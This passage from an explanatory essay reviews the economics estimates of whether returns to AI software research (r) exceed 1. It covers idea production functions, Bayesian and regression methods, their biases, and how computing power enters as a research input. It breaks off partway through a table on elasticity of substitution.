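With fewer than four values of A, the model has no unique best fit. Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes one's beliefs before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. Erdil and colleagues use priors for λ and β that each have a median of 1 and put 90 percent of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The implied range for r is wider, from 0.03 to 37.

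For software that solves linear programming problems, a common kind of optimization, the only output data they had was that efficiency doubled about every 6.3 years between 1998 and 2018. Updating on that and the number of authors narrowed the 90 percent range for r to between 0.25 and 3.1, with a median of 1.08. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.51. λ could still be anywhere between 0.2 and 5.8, because a single average growth rate helps estimate r but barely constrains either exponent.

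Unlike the ratio, this method gives a range, but a single data point is not enough to tell whether the model is right. The prior includes an expected initial rate of progress, and Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice has a large effect. When Ho and Whitfill applied the method to counts of AI papers, they noted that such estimates can put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of new ideas. They regard this as unrealistic and hope that r is more reliable than its parts.

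### Flat years, feedback and delays

All four methods can give wrong estimates when the data do not measure what the model assumes they measure. The table shows how a few plausible complications affect the regression on the invented series.

| Change | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| No new record in year 6, and the analyst drops that year | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| No new record in year 6, and the analyst merges years 6 and 7 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
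| The analyst matches each gain with the previous year's authors | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| The analyst removes a third of the gains in years 6 and 7 as the effect of a new method | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

In the second and third rows, the year 6 record arrives a few weeks late and falls in year 7, so the gain for year 6 is zero. Dropping year 6 leaves a single gain of 1.02 in the year with the fastest growth in authors, which exaggerates the effect of effort. Merging the two years avoids this but averages away part of the surge. The two fixes give estimates of λ that differ by more than a factor of two. A model with random jumps can handle a flat year, but estimating the typical jump size requires enough jumps, and Stockfish had one very large one in about eleven years.

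The fourth row concerns the delay between research and results. Authors in this series produce their gains within the year, so an analyst who assumes a one-year delay estimates λ at less than half its true value. Real delays are unknown and probably vary between projects. With only nine observations, the delay that best fits the data may well do so by accident. On a steady path, a constant delay does not distort the ratio, because last year's effort grew at the same rate as this year's.

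The last row shows the effect of reverse causation. Suppose that researchers joined the field in years 6 and 7 because someone had just found a promising method, and that this method would have produced a third of the gains in those years without the added researchers. Removing those gains reduces the estimate of λ from 0.55 to 0.14, since nearly all the evidence about λ came from those two years. The sudden changes in effort that make it possible to distinguish λ from β are also the ones most likely to have a cause that also affects progress.

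The textbook chapter *Production Functions and Productivity* traces this problem to Marschak and Andrews, who pointed out in 1944 that firms choose their inputs partly in response to their productivity. A firm that is doing well hires more people, so some of its success appears in a regression as an effect of the hiring. The estimated effect is typically too high for inputs that firms can change quickly, such as labor, and too low for those that adjust slowly, such as capital. In research the bias could also run the other way, because if funders send people to fields that have stalled, the estimate of λ will be too low.

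The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only through its effect on research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none that was clearly more believable than assuming no reverse causation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the local wage for skilled workers as an instrument to study a related question, whether AI companies use more computing power per researcher when researchers become more expensive. The local wage clearly affects what a company pays, and Whitfill and Wu argue that it has no other short-run effect on how a global company does research. An instrument for r would have to change the number of researchers without being related to how promising their field is. An unexpected change in visa rules might do this.

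An experiment would not need an instrument. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they innovate. This would measure the effect of more computing power rather than more researchers. They acknowledge that testing innovations at the scale of the largest models would take as much computation as those models do, which few organizations can afford.

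### Errors in the stock and short series

An error in a record enters the regression twice, through the stock and through the growth that follows. If the true log-odds are 1.00 and the next gain is 0.40, a record inflated by chance to 1.10 reduces the measured gain to 0.30. The larger stock and slower growth make it look as if progress had become harder. Random errors of 0.1 in the log-odds, about two percentage points in the middle of the scale, would raise the estimate of β in the invented series from 0.53 to about 0.70. They would also raise the estimate of λ to about 0.76, because the two regressors are highly correlated, so r would rise only to about 1.1.

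Mismeasured effort can also distort β. If researchers' average ability falls as a field expands, an analyst who measures effort by the number of researchers will mistake the weaker results for greater difficulty. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, consider this effect substantial but temporary, so a β estimated during an expansion would overstate how hard research will be once the expansion ends.

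Douglas and Verstyuk have data on AI papers and patents going back decades, but they point out that several decades of annual observations are a small sample when each year resembles the last. If the correlation between one year's error and the next is 0.5, 30 annual observations estimate an average about as precisely as ten independent ones. Douglas and Verstyuk therefore took the weight of computing power from industry accounts and estimated only a constant for each output series. Their model tracks the long-run trends well, but many other models would too, because the inputs and outputs all rise.

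Better data probably exist inside AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) propose in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. One purpose of the proposal is to improve estimates of r.

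### Pooling many benchmarks

Combining benchmarks into a panel, a dataset that follows many units over time, provides more observations. Forty benchmarks with nine yearly gains each provide 360. Effort also surges at different times in different subfields, which weakens the correlation between ln A and ln R and helps separate λ from β.

A panel regression normally assumes that λ and β are the same for every benchmark. For β this is doubtful even if research is equally difficult in every subfield. When the stock is the odds, the measured difficulty parameter is β/b, where b depends on how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A separate constant for each benchmark corrects for the effect of b on the average growth rate, but not for its effect on the measured difficulty parameter. Estimating a separate β for each benchmark would solve this, but it would use up much of the extra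 information the panel provides.

The observations are also less independent than they look, because a new chip or training method can raise many records in the same year. If the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, an average over 40 benchmarks is only about as precise as an average over three independent ones. Adding a constant for each year removes these shared shocks, but the estimate then depends on comparisons between subfields. Reverse causation may be worse there, since a researcher can move to a more promising subfield more easily than a newcomer can enter machine learning.

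Besiroglu and colleagues pool individual papers instead of yearly records. They use 96 results on image classification and 40 on object detection, and their regression is

ln(growth) = constant for the year and benchmark + γ·ln(human capital) + κ·ln(computing power)

where γ and κ are elasticities. Because teams in the same year share published knowledge, the constant absorbs the whole term −β·ln A. Nobody has to measure the stock, and a general rush into the field does not affect the result. Pooling also improves precision. The standard error of γ is 0.165 for object detection alone and 0.088 for both benchmarks together, and a statistical test favors the pooled model.

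However, this regression can't estimate β, which is needed to calculate r. Its γ measures the effect of one team having more skill than its rivals, whereas the λ of the whole field measures the effect of every team growing at once and increasingly duplicating each other's work. Reverse causation can also remain if laboratories give more computing power to the projects that already look most promising.

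## Is AI research becoming less productive?

Research productivity has fallen in most of the fields that economists have examined, and the first study to apply their model to machine learning benchmarks found it falling there too. Later estimates of the returns to research effort, r, in AI software are mostly above 1. These estimates don't contradict the finding of falling productivity, because r and research productivity measure different things. The evidence for falling productivity is fairly strong, but the estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

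### The first estimates from benchmarks

Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, applied the growth model to records on 93 benchmarks, mostly in computer vision and language. It matched those records to the number of authors publishing in each area and found that research productivity was falling by between 4 and 26 percent a year. Productivity would halve in 17 years at the slowest of these rates and in a little over two years at the fastest.

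Fifty-six of the measures of progress came from computer vision. According to What's New Under the Sun, research effort in that field rose tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress. If the tenfold rise took ten years and progress was steady, research productivity would have fallen by 21 percent a year. Besiroglu found the same pattern in language and in machine learning on graphs (networks such as molecules or social ties).

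The ceiling on benchmark scores can produce part of such a decline. Suppose the odds of a correct answer double every year, and the record score rises from 50 percent to 67, 80, 89 and 94. The odds grow at a constant rate, but the yearly growth of the raw score drops from 33 percent to 6. A constant number of researchers would seem to have lost more than four fifths of their productivity in three years. Any estimate based on scores near 100 percent needs a correction. But the ceiling is unlikely to have hidden enough growth across so many benchmarks to offset a tenfold rise in effort.

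The dissertation is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, the people who published on image classification were mostly the ones who improved its benchmark records, so it made sense to match authors to benchmarks by topic. Today one general-purpose model can set records in many subjects at once, and the company that built it may publish little about how it did so.

Some evidence of declining productivity does not depend on benchmarks. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* finds that the average team behind an academic AI paper grew between 1983 and 2023, and that the trend is even stronger among prominent papers of the last decade or so. If papers contain about as much new knowledge as they used to, larger teams mean less new knowledge per person. However, teams may also have grown because experiments became bigger or because researchers now list contributors as authors more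 readily, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of effort with results.

Research productivity has fallen in many fields outside AI but not in all of them, so a decline in AI is unsurprising, though it was not inevitable. What's New Under the Sun reports that sales growth per research worker fell from one decade to the next at most publicly traded American firms, and that other economists found a similar decline in Germany and a much steeper one in China. But for cotton and wheat, research effort stayed roughly constant for long periods while yields grew steadily. Between 1996 and 2015, research productivity rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others. In Germany's information services sector, it was higher from 2006 to 2015 than in the decade before.

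### Estimates of r for AI software

Later studies have mostly used algorithmic efficiency, rather than benchmark scores, to measure the knowledge stock. Erdil and colleagues combined published efficiency figures with author counts in four areas of software and estimated r by Bayesian methods. Each range in the table contains 90 percent of the probability.

| Area | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | Range |
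|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Efficiency here refers to how much practice the system needs rather than how much computation it uses. The estimate covers only four years.

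The highest estimate, for satisfiability solvers, has the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues based its doubling time on one sentence in the abstract of an earlier study, which states that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. They assigned the algorithms the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

For the chess program Stockfish, where the data are much better, Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is clearly above 0 but not clearly below 1. As a check, they fitted the model to the first 80 percent of observations and used it to predict the rest. The later observations were about 16 times as likely under a model in which research effort affects progress as under one in which it does not. They consider this only a slight advantage.

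Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, builds on these estimates and gives a best guess for r of between 1 and 4. It defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. On a steady path this equals λ/β, because cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort. They can differ on other paths. If λ and β are both 0.5 and effort is constant, software eventually quadruples with each doubling of cumulative effort, so r is 2 by Forethought's definition, although λ/β is 1.

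Eth and Davidson add evidence from algorithms in general, citing a survey in which the median class of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States rose about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20-fold to 25-fold, or roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They advise taking this number with "an especially large grain of salt". Another reason for caution is that close to half of the classes in the survey hardly improved at all. With a few more stagnant classes in the sample, the median and the estimate of r would have been close to zero.

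The upper part of Forethought's range comes mostly from two adjustments. Eth and Davidson argue that the efficiency figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better supporting software, and that counting them could raise r by a factor of up to two. They add that new capabilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, could plausibly raise r by another factor of two.

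Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. The first adds output without adding the researchers who produced it. If their number grew faster than the number of authors already counted, the correct adjustment would be smaller. Eth and Davidson point out that the second may count some gains twice, because companies often use more efficient training to build more capable models. They also lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where the supply of computing power stops growing.

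Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied Erdil and colleagues' method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. Chan and colleagues, who base much of their own analysis on the resulting estimates, report that the central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include 1.

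Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. By their figures, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, research effort grew 3.2-fold a year. They put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year, which gives an r of 0.96. This is lower than any of their central estimates from paper counts, mainly because OpenAI expanded its research faster than the wider field did.

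### How productivity can fall while r is above 1

If research effort grows while the knowledge stock grows at a constant rate, each unit of effort contributes less to that growth, so research productivity falls. On a steady path, r is above 1 only if the stock grows faster than effort. Research productivity can fall even when this condition holds.

Suppose effort grows 20 percent a year and the stock 30 percent, both continuously compounded. A field that begins with 1,000 researchers has about 7,400 after ten years. The stock is still growing 30 percent a year, so each researcher contributes less than a seventh as much to its growth rate, and research productivity has fallen by 86 percent. Over the same ten years, the stock has doubled 4.3 times (a 20-fold increase) while effort has doubled 2.9 times, so r is 1.5.

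The idea production function shows why productivity reveals so little about r. Dividing the growth rate of the stock by effort gives

research productivity = δ·R^(λ−1)·A^(−β)

which changes at the rate

−(1−λ)·g_R − β·g_A

The first term is the loss from added duplication and the second is the loss from added difficulty. On a steady path, β·g_A equals λ·g_R, so the two terms sum to −g_R and productivity falls as fast as effort grows, whatever the value of r.

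The next table applies this to actual growth rates. The rates for chips come from Bloom and colleagues, and those in the other rows come from Erdil and colleagues. The values of r come from simple division, which assumes steady growth in each field.

| Field | Effort, yearly growth | Knowledge stock, yearly growth | Yearly fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 89% | 152% | 47% | 1.5 |
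| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 113% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 9% | 41% | 8% | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 8% | 12% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Computer chips | 7% | 42% | 7% | 5 |
| American economy | 5% | 1.4% | 5% | 0.3 |

Productivity fell in every field, and there is no sign that it fell faster where r is low. It fell fastest in computer vision, which has an r well above 1, and slowest in the American economy, which has by far the lowest r. The computer vision data that give an r of 1.5 also imply a steeper fall in productivity than any in Besiroglu's dissertation, because Erdil and colleagues used a narrow count of authors that started near zero. A steep fall mostly means that a field was adding researchers quickly. This may also be why sales growth per research worker fell more steeply in China than in the United States or Germany, since Chinese companies were expanding their research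 faster.

Falling productivity does not show how much harder ideas have become to find, either. In the example with growth rates of 20 and 30 percent, productivity falls 20 percent a year. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, duplication accounts for 2 of those 20 points and difficulty for 18. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, duplication accounts for 14 and difficulty for 6. Both pairs fit steady growth equally well. If hiring stopped, duplication would stop getting worse immediately, but further progress would still make ideas harder to find.

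Forethought illustrates how r relates to difficulty with an imaginary field in which researchers must first write 2 papers to double the efficiency of their software. If each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, research is getting harder, yet r is about 1.7. If each takes three times as many, r is about 0.6. An r of 1 means that each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. This threshold matters in the debate about automated research because, if AI systems did all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software could double the research effort.

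The old dispute over whether steady absolute gains count as decline also fits this scheme. With steady absolute gains, β is 1, so r equals λ. If researchers duplicate any of each other's work, r is below 1, and doubling the stock takes more than twice the effort even though research has not become harder in absolute terms.

### Which side of 1?

For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the answer depends on the efficiency estimate used. Erdil and colleagues used a doubling time of nine months for computer vision. Forethought also reports an OpenAI study in which the computation needed to train image recognition systems to a fixed level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. With the same growth in authors, that slower rate gives an r of 0.8 instead of 1.5. The two studies cover different years, so part of the gap may reflect a real acceleration.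 In reinforcement learning, the doubling time for Atari games ranged from 10 to 18 months, depending on the score required. At 18 months, r would be about 1.0 instead of 1.7.

The calculation for OpenAI is just as sensitive to the assumed growth in efficiency. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found at the scale of the largest models, r would be 0.8. It would be about 1.6 with the sixfold growth that Ho and colleagues derived from their capability scale, and 2.0 with Ho's later guess of tenfold growth. The efficiency estimates cover different periods and stages of training, but the resulting values of r differ by as much as those of optimists and sceptics.

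Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates for AI measure the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of automated researchers a company could employ depends more directly on the efficiency of running one. They add that nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for the two. In image recognition, at least the rates of progress were similar. The OpenAI work that Forethought cites found that the computation needed to run a system fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled every 15 months, compared with every 16 months for training. For language models, one informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

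Erdil and colleagues estimate the probability that r is above 1 at between 75 and 95 percent for computer vision, a little over 75 percent for reinforcement learning and not much over half for linear programming. But their prior already put this probability at half. Their ranges for r are also valid only if the model and the author count are right. For computer vision, a broader definition of the field would raise r substantially, as the comparison of narrow and broad author counts showed.

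If researchers partly repeat each other's work, λ should be below 1. It is a warning sign, then, that the median estimate of λ is above 1 in all four areas that Erdil and colleagues analysed by Bayesian methods. The estimate for computer vision is 1.4, which would mean that twice as many researchers produce 2.7 times as many new ideas. For satisfiability solvers it is 2.1, which would mean more than four times as many. The estimates by Ho and Whitfill have the same problem, with an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01 according to Chan and colleagues.

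These estimates don't rule out duplication. The 90 percent range for λ in computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6.0, so the data barely constrain it. Estimates of λ above 1 could also arise because computing power grew along with the number of authors. A model that leaves out computing power attributes its contribution to researchers, and so overstates how much adding researchers speeds up progress.

Ho and Whitfill hope that r is reliable even if λ is not, but this is only partly true. Erdil and colleagues show that, when effort rises continuously, dividing the growth rates gives the right r if λ is large but can mislead if λ is small. Overestimating λ tends to make a field look as if it were on its steady path, so some catch-up progress is attributed to rising effort. For Stockfish, the fuller model cut r to about a third of the value from simple division. The correction may not be as large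 for language models or computer vision, but requiring λ to be below 1 would probably lower those estimates of r too.

The studies also overlap, so they confirm each other less than independent studies would. Forethought relies heavily on the estimates of Erdil and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill use the same method and two of the same fields, and Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill. An error in the efficiency figure for computer vision or in the choice of prior would therefore affect several of the studies. The estimates of r for Stockfish and OpenAI are the most independent, and both are slightly below 1.

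Chan and colleagues list reasons why historical estimates of r may be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years covered by the data, and some improvements, such as the Transformer, are worth much more at large scale, so the estimates are probably higher than the returns would be with a fixed supply of computing power. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise r. Chan and colleagues also argue that a more capable system may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case counting efficiency alone understates what research achieves.

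The value of r can also change over time. Forethought argues that it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a physical limit to what software can do on given hardware, although that limit may be far above human ability. An accurate estimate of average r over the past decade could therefore be too high for the next decade.

These uncertainties make it hard to exclude values of r from about 0.5 to 3 for AI software. The fall in research productivity is much more certain, because effort has grown so fast that only a very large error in measured progress could overturn this finding. An error of a factor of two is enough to change the conclusion about r.

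### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned much of what they can from the available historical data, in which computing power, staff and performance all rose together. They also doubt that the model is reliable far outside the conditions economists designed it for. In a whole economy, research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated research could increase effort by orders of magnitude within a few years.

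Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments to measure how much progress comes from better training data, in addition to their proposal to assign computing budgets to researchers at random. Existing studies compare published models that differ in both data and algorithms. A team could instead train an old design on new data and a new design on old data, then compare both with the original combinations. If most of the improvement came from the data, estimates of r that treat all progress as better algorithms would be misleading. Automated researchers might still make rapid progress, since AI systems can also filter data or produce more of it.

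They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can find improvements with little computing power, and a limited supply of it would hold them back less. If they don't, each new idea needs an expensive test, and past progress probably depended on growing budgets as well as growing numbers of people. A cheaper alternative to an experiment would be to check whether past advances came mainly from the laboratories with the most computing power, or repeatedly from the same few researchers.

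None of these designs measures r directly. Randomly assigning computing budgets would show how much computing power matters at a given moment, but β describes how progress changes as the knowledge stock grows. To estimate β, an experiment would also have to vary that stock, for instance by starting some teams with the methods of 2018 and others with those of 2025. Even then, people who already know the newer methods could not easily forget them. An experiment lasting months could also miss the duplication that matters for a forecast, which may develop over years as a field expands.

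The argument against historical data is weaker for companies' unpublished records of research spending, but the newest records will be harder to interpret than older ones. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. A count of human researchers therefore leaves out a growing part of research effort, and an estimate of r based on it will be too high.

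## Adding computing power as an input

A benchmark record may come as much from a larger training run as from a better method. Scaling laws show how much performance can improve from added compute alone. In most of the cases that Douglas and Verstyuk cite, performance improves as training compute raised to a power between 0.05 and 0.15. If errors fall with an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of them. A model that scored 80 percent would then score 84 percent, which adds 0.28 to the log-odds without any new idea.

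Adding computing power to the idea production function avoids crediting researchers with gains that came from computing power. However, the available estimates of how much weight it should have differ by a factor of two or more, and there is no reliable answer to whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of it.

### Estimates from computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021, with their scores and the computation used to train them. Research Professional News (2024) reported the study's later publication in the journal *Research Policy*. In the notation used here, its equation is

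dA/dt = δ·K^κ·H^γ·A^(1−β)

where K is computing capital and H is human capital, which they infer from the authors' publication records. This is the idea production function with research effort split into two inputs. The duplication parameter λ is κ + γ, and effort R is K^(κ/λ)·H^(γ/λ).

The growth of the stock is the gain in log-odds over a baseline model. The table gives the estimated exponents, with ranges covering regressions with and without a time trend. The last column is computing power's share of the sum of the two exponents, κ/(κ+γ).

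| Benchmark | Computing power (κ) | Human capital (γ) | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.111–0.140 | 0.246–0.350 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 0.246–0.253 | 0.319–0.352 | 41–44% |
| Both together | 0.145–0.176 | 0.278–0.298 | 34–37% |

With the lower of the combined estimates, doubling a team's computing power raises its rate of progress by 11 percent, and doubling its human capital raises it by 21 percent. Doubling both raises it by 34 percent.

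Although computing power has a smaller exponent than human capital, it can account for most of the growth in research effort because it has grown much faster. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the computation used in milestone models doubled roughly every six months, or quadrupled each year. Suppose that human capital grew 25 percent a year over the same period. At a given stock of knowledge, the growth in computing power would raise the flow of new ideas by 22 percent a year, and the growth in human capital by 6 percent. Together they would raise it by 30 percent, so an analyst who left out computing power would estimate a λ of about 1.2 instead of 0.28, similar to the estimates above 1 from author counts.

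The estimates are fairly stable. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the regression up to a million times, leaving out a few randomly chosen observations each time, and most results stayed close to the originals. Comparing papers within periods of 6 or 18 months instead of a year also made little difference to the combined estimates. But the sample includes only papers that reported enough detail to calculate the computation used. If authors with large, well-organized training runs are more likely to report such details, the estimate of κ is too high. Both benchmarks also have an unusually large supply of labelled images, and computing power may contribute less in fields where data are scarce.

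A more basic problem is that K measures computing power in the final training run, which produces the score. A team that trains a known design on ten times as much hardware will usually beat its baseline, and the regression counts the gain as new knowledge. The estimate of κ therefore reflects both how much computing power helps researchers find better methods and how much it raises the score of any given method. Only the first effect belongs in the idea production function. Separating the two would require data on how much computation each team used for experiments, which papers rarely report.

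### From research budgets to economic growth

If companies choose the cheapest combination of inputs, the shares in the table are also the shares of research spending that should go to computing power. American universities spend about 4 percent of their direct research budgets on equipment and software, and about 6 percent in science and engineering. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore conclude that deep learning research is roughly five times as capital-intensive as other American science and engineering. But equipment takes 14 percent of the budget in chemistry and 15 percent in physics, so deep learning is less than three times as capital-intensive as those fields. The comparison also uses a calculated share for deep learning but actual purchases for universities, and the university figures may leave out rented computing time.

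Capital intensity matters for growth because an economy can accumulate capital faster than its population grows. Suppose that population grows at a rate n, and that all researchers use capital as well as labor. Along a steady path, capital grows as fast as total output, at the rate g_A + n. The growth rate of technology stays constant if the effects of more capital and more people exactly offset the effect of rising difficulty:

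β·g_A = κ·(g_A + n) + γ·n, so g_A = (κ + γ)·n/(β − κ)

A higher κ raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. The lower denominator reflects a feedback loop in which better technology raises output, higher output pays for more research capital, and this capital improves technology further.

Besiroglu and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.4, based on earlier studies of research, and choose κ to match their estimated computing share. For shares of 34 and 37 percent, κ is 0.21 and 0.24. With population growth of 1 percent a year, which reproduces their published results, the formula gives productivity growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year. American productivity growth averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1948 and 2021, so widespread use of deep learning in research would make productivity grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast. The new rate would be 2.6 to 3 times the average since 2000, which is 0.8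 percent.

This forecast is much less secure than the elasticities because it uses their ratio but not their size. The estimated exponents add up to between 0.42 and 0.47, whereas those in the forecast add up to more than 0.6. Putting the estimates for κ and γ directly into the formula gives growth of only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. That is still more than the 0.9 percent the formula gives for a capital share of 6 percent, but far from double the historical rate.

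The human-capital score has no natural unit. This is a reason to take γ from other studies, but it also affects the computing share. If the score equals the square of true human capital, the correct γ is twice the estimate, the computing share falls from 34 to 21 percent, and the forecast falls from 2.1 to 1.3 percent.

The forecast also differs greatly between the two benchmarks. It is 1.6 to 1.8 percent with the image-classification estimates and 3.1 to 3.9 percent with the object-detection estimates. Small differences in κ have large effects because κ is subtracted from β in the denominator. The calculation assumes that other sciences can use computing power as productively as computer vision did. Besiroglu and colleagues expect many of them to do so because deep learning relies on similar techniques across fields, but they acknowledge that slow adoption would delay the effect.

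### An exponent from payroll data

Douglas and Verstyuk avoid estimating the weight of computing power from AI results at all. Their production function is

Y = c·K^0.2·L^0.8

where Y is research output, K is the computing capacity installed in the United States and L is the number of computer scientists. They write A for the constant c, but it is not the knowledge stock. To measure K, they divide each year's investment in computers by the price of computation, add up the results and subtract depreciation.

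The exponent of 0.2 comes from the research industry's payroll share. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives about 0.45. Only the constant c is fitted, so the exponents cannot be adjusted to improve the match. Reverse causation cannot bias the exponents either, because they do not come from a regression on AI progress.

Computing capacity doubles about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents double about every ten. The equation offers a simple explanation. If L is constant, an exponent of 0.2 on computing capacity means that output takes five times as long to double as computing capacity does. However, L, the number of computer scientists, also rose. If it grew 3 percent a year, the equation implies that output would double every seven and a half years.

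Douglas and Verstyuk compare the predictions with six measures of output. R² is the proportion of the variation in a measure that the equation accounts for.

| Measure of output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents per year | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers per year | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess program ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Aggregate State of the Art Index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
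| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

A high R² is easy to achieve when series rise steadily, so these values are less impressive than they look. If a measure and its prediction both follow straight lines on a logarithmic scale, an equation that predicts only half the true growth rate still has an R² of 0.75. For example, the Aggregate State of the Art Index has an R² of 0.73, but it doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, more than three times as fast as the number of papers, so one equation with the same inputs cannot give the right growth rate for both.

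Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that computing power for AI has grown faster than computing power in general. If it doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022, as the computation used in individual milestone models did, an exponent of 0.2 would make output double every 2.5 years even without more researchers. They note that this faster growth would improve the fit for the index and most other measures but worsen it for papers. A higher exponent on computing power would also improve the fit for the index, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the data.

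Douglas and Verstyuk see further support in the scaling laws, whose exponents of around 0.1 they consider remarkably close to 0.2. But a hundredfold increase in computing power multiplies output by 2.5 with an exponent of 0.2 and by only 1.6 with an exponent of 0.1. They recognize that the two exponents also describe different things. A scaling law describes how one design improves with a larger training run, while the production function covers all the work of researchers who invent, test and select designs. They add that 0.2 may be an upper bound, because it includes the contribution of other inputs such as energy.

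Unlike a payroll share, a scaling exponent depends on the unit of output, as r does. The similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 is therefore weak evidence for the production function. For the same reason, a single payroll share is unlikely to be the right exponent for papers, chess ratings and benchmark scores.

### Stocks and flows

Douglas and Verstyuk describe Y as a flow of output, the amount researchers produce in a year. Papers and patents per year fit this description, but benchmark records, chess ratings and the Aggregate State of the Art Index are stocks, because their levels reflect everything researchers have achieved so far. In the idea production function, this year's inputs determine how much the stock grows, not its total size.

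The level of an index can stand for a flow only when the index grows at a constant rate g. Its yearly addition is then g times its level, so the two rise at the same rate and the constant c absorbs the difference between them.

Suppose that the index rose from 80 to 100 last year and that research inputs fall 10 percent this year. If the equation describes the yearly addition to the index, the gain shrinks from 20 points to 18 and the index reaches 118. If it describes the level of the index, the index should fall to 90, but records cannot fall. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote. When inputs fall but the index does not, they would have to conclude that productivity had risen, in this example by at least 11 percent.

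The choice between levels and flows matters most when predicting what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Applied to levels, the equation implies that benchmark records would stop improving immediately, whereas applied to flows it implies that the index would keep gaining 20 points a year. The flow version is the idea production function with λ and β both equal to 1, so the existing stock of ideas neither helps nor hinders the search for new ones. This model is coherent, but testing it would require comparing inputs with the yearly change in the index. The reported fit for the index is evidence that inputs and records have both risen, but it cannot support forecasts for a period in which inputs grow more slowly.

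### When only one input grows

Besiroglu et al. and Douglas and Verstyuk both use Cobb-Douglas production functions, in which each input has a constant exponent. A one percent increase in researchers therefore always has the same percentage effect on output, however little computing power each researcher has. This may be a reasonable approximation while both inputs grow, but it is a strong assumption for a laboratory that adds researchers without adding chips.

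A more general form uses the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to computing power. Write E for experimental compute, L for researchers and s for the weight of compute. Then

R = [s·E^ρ + (1−s)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas form E^s·L^(1−s).

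For example, take a laboratory in which E, L and R all equal 1 and both inputs have a weight of one half. It hires ten times as many researchers but gets no more computing power. With the Cobb-Douglas form, research effort rises to 10^0.5, or 3.2 times its original level. If the inputs are strong complements with a σ of 0.2, ρ is −4 and effort is

R = (0.5 + 0.5·10^(−4))^(−1/4) = 1.19

Tenfold hiring therefore raises effort by 220 percent in one case and 19 percent in the other. The table extends the example to larger increases and other values of σ.

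| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
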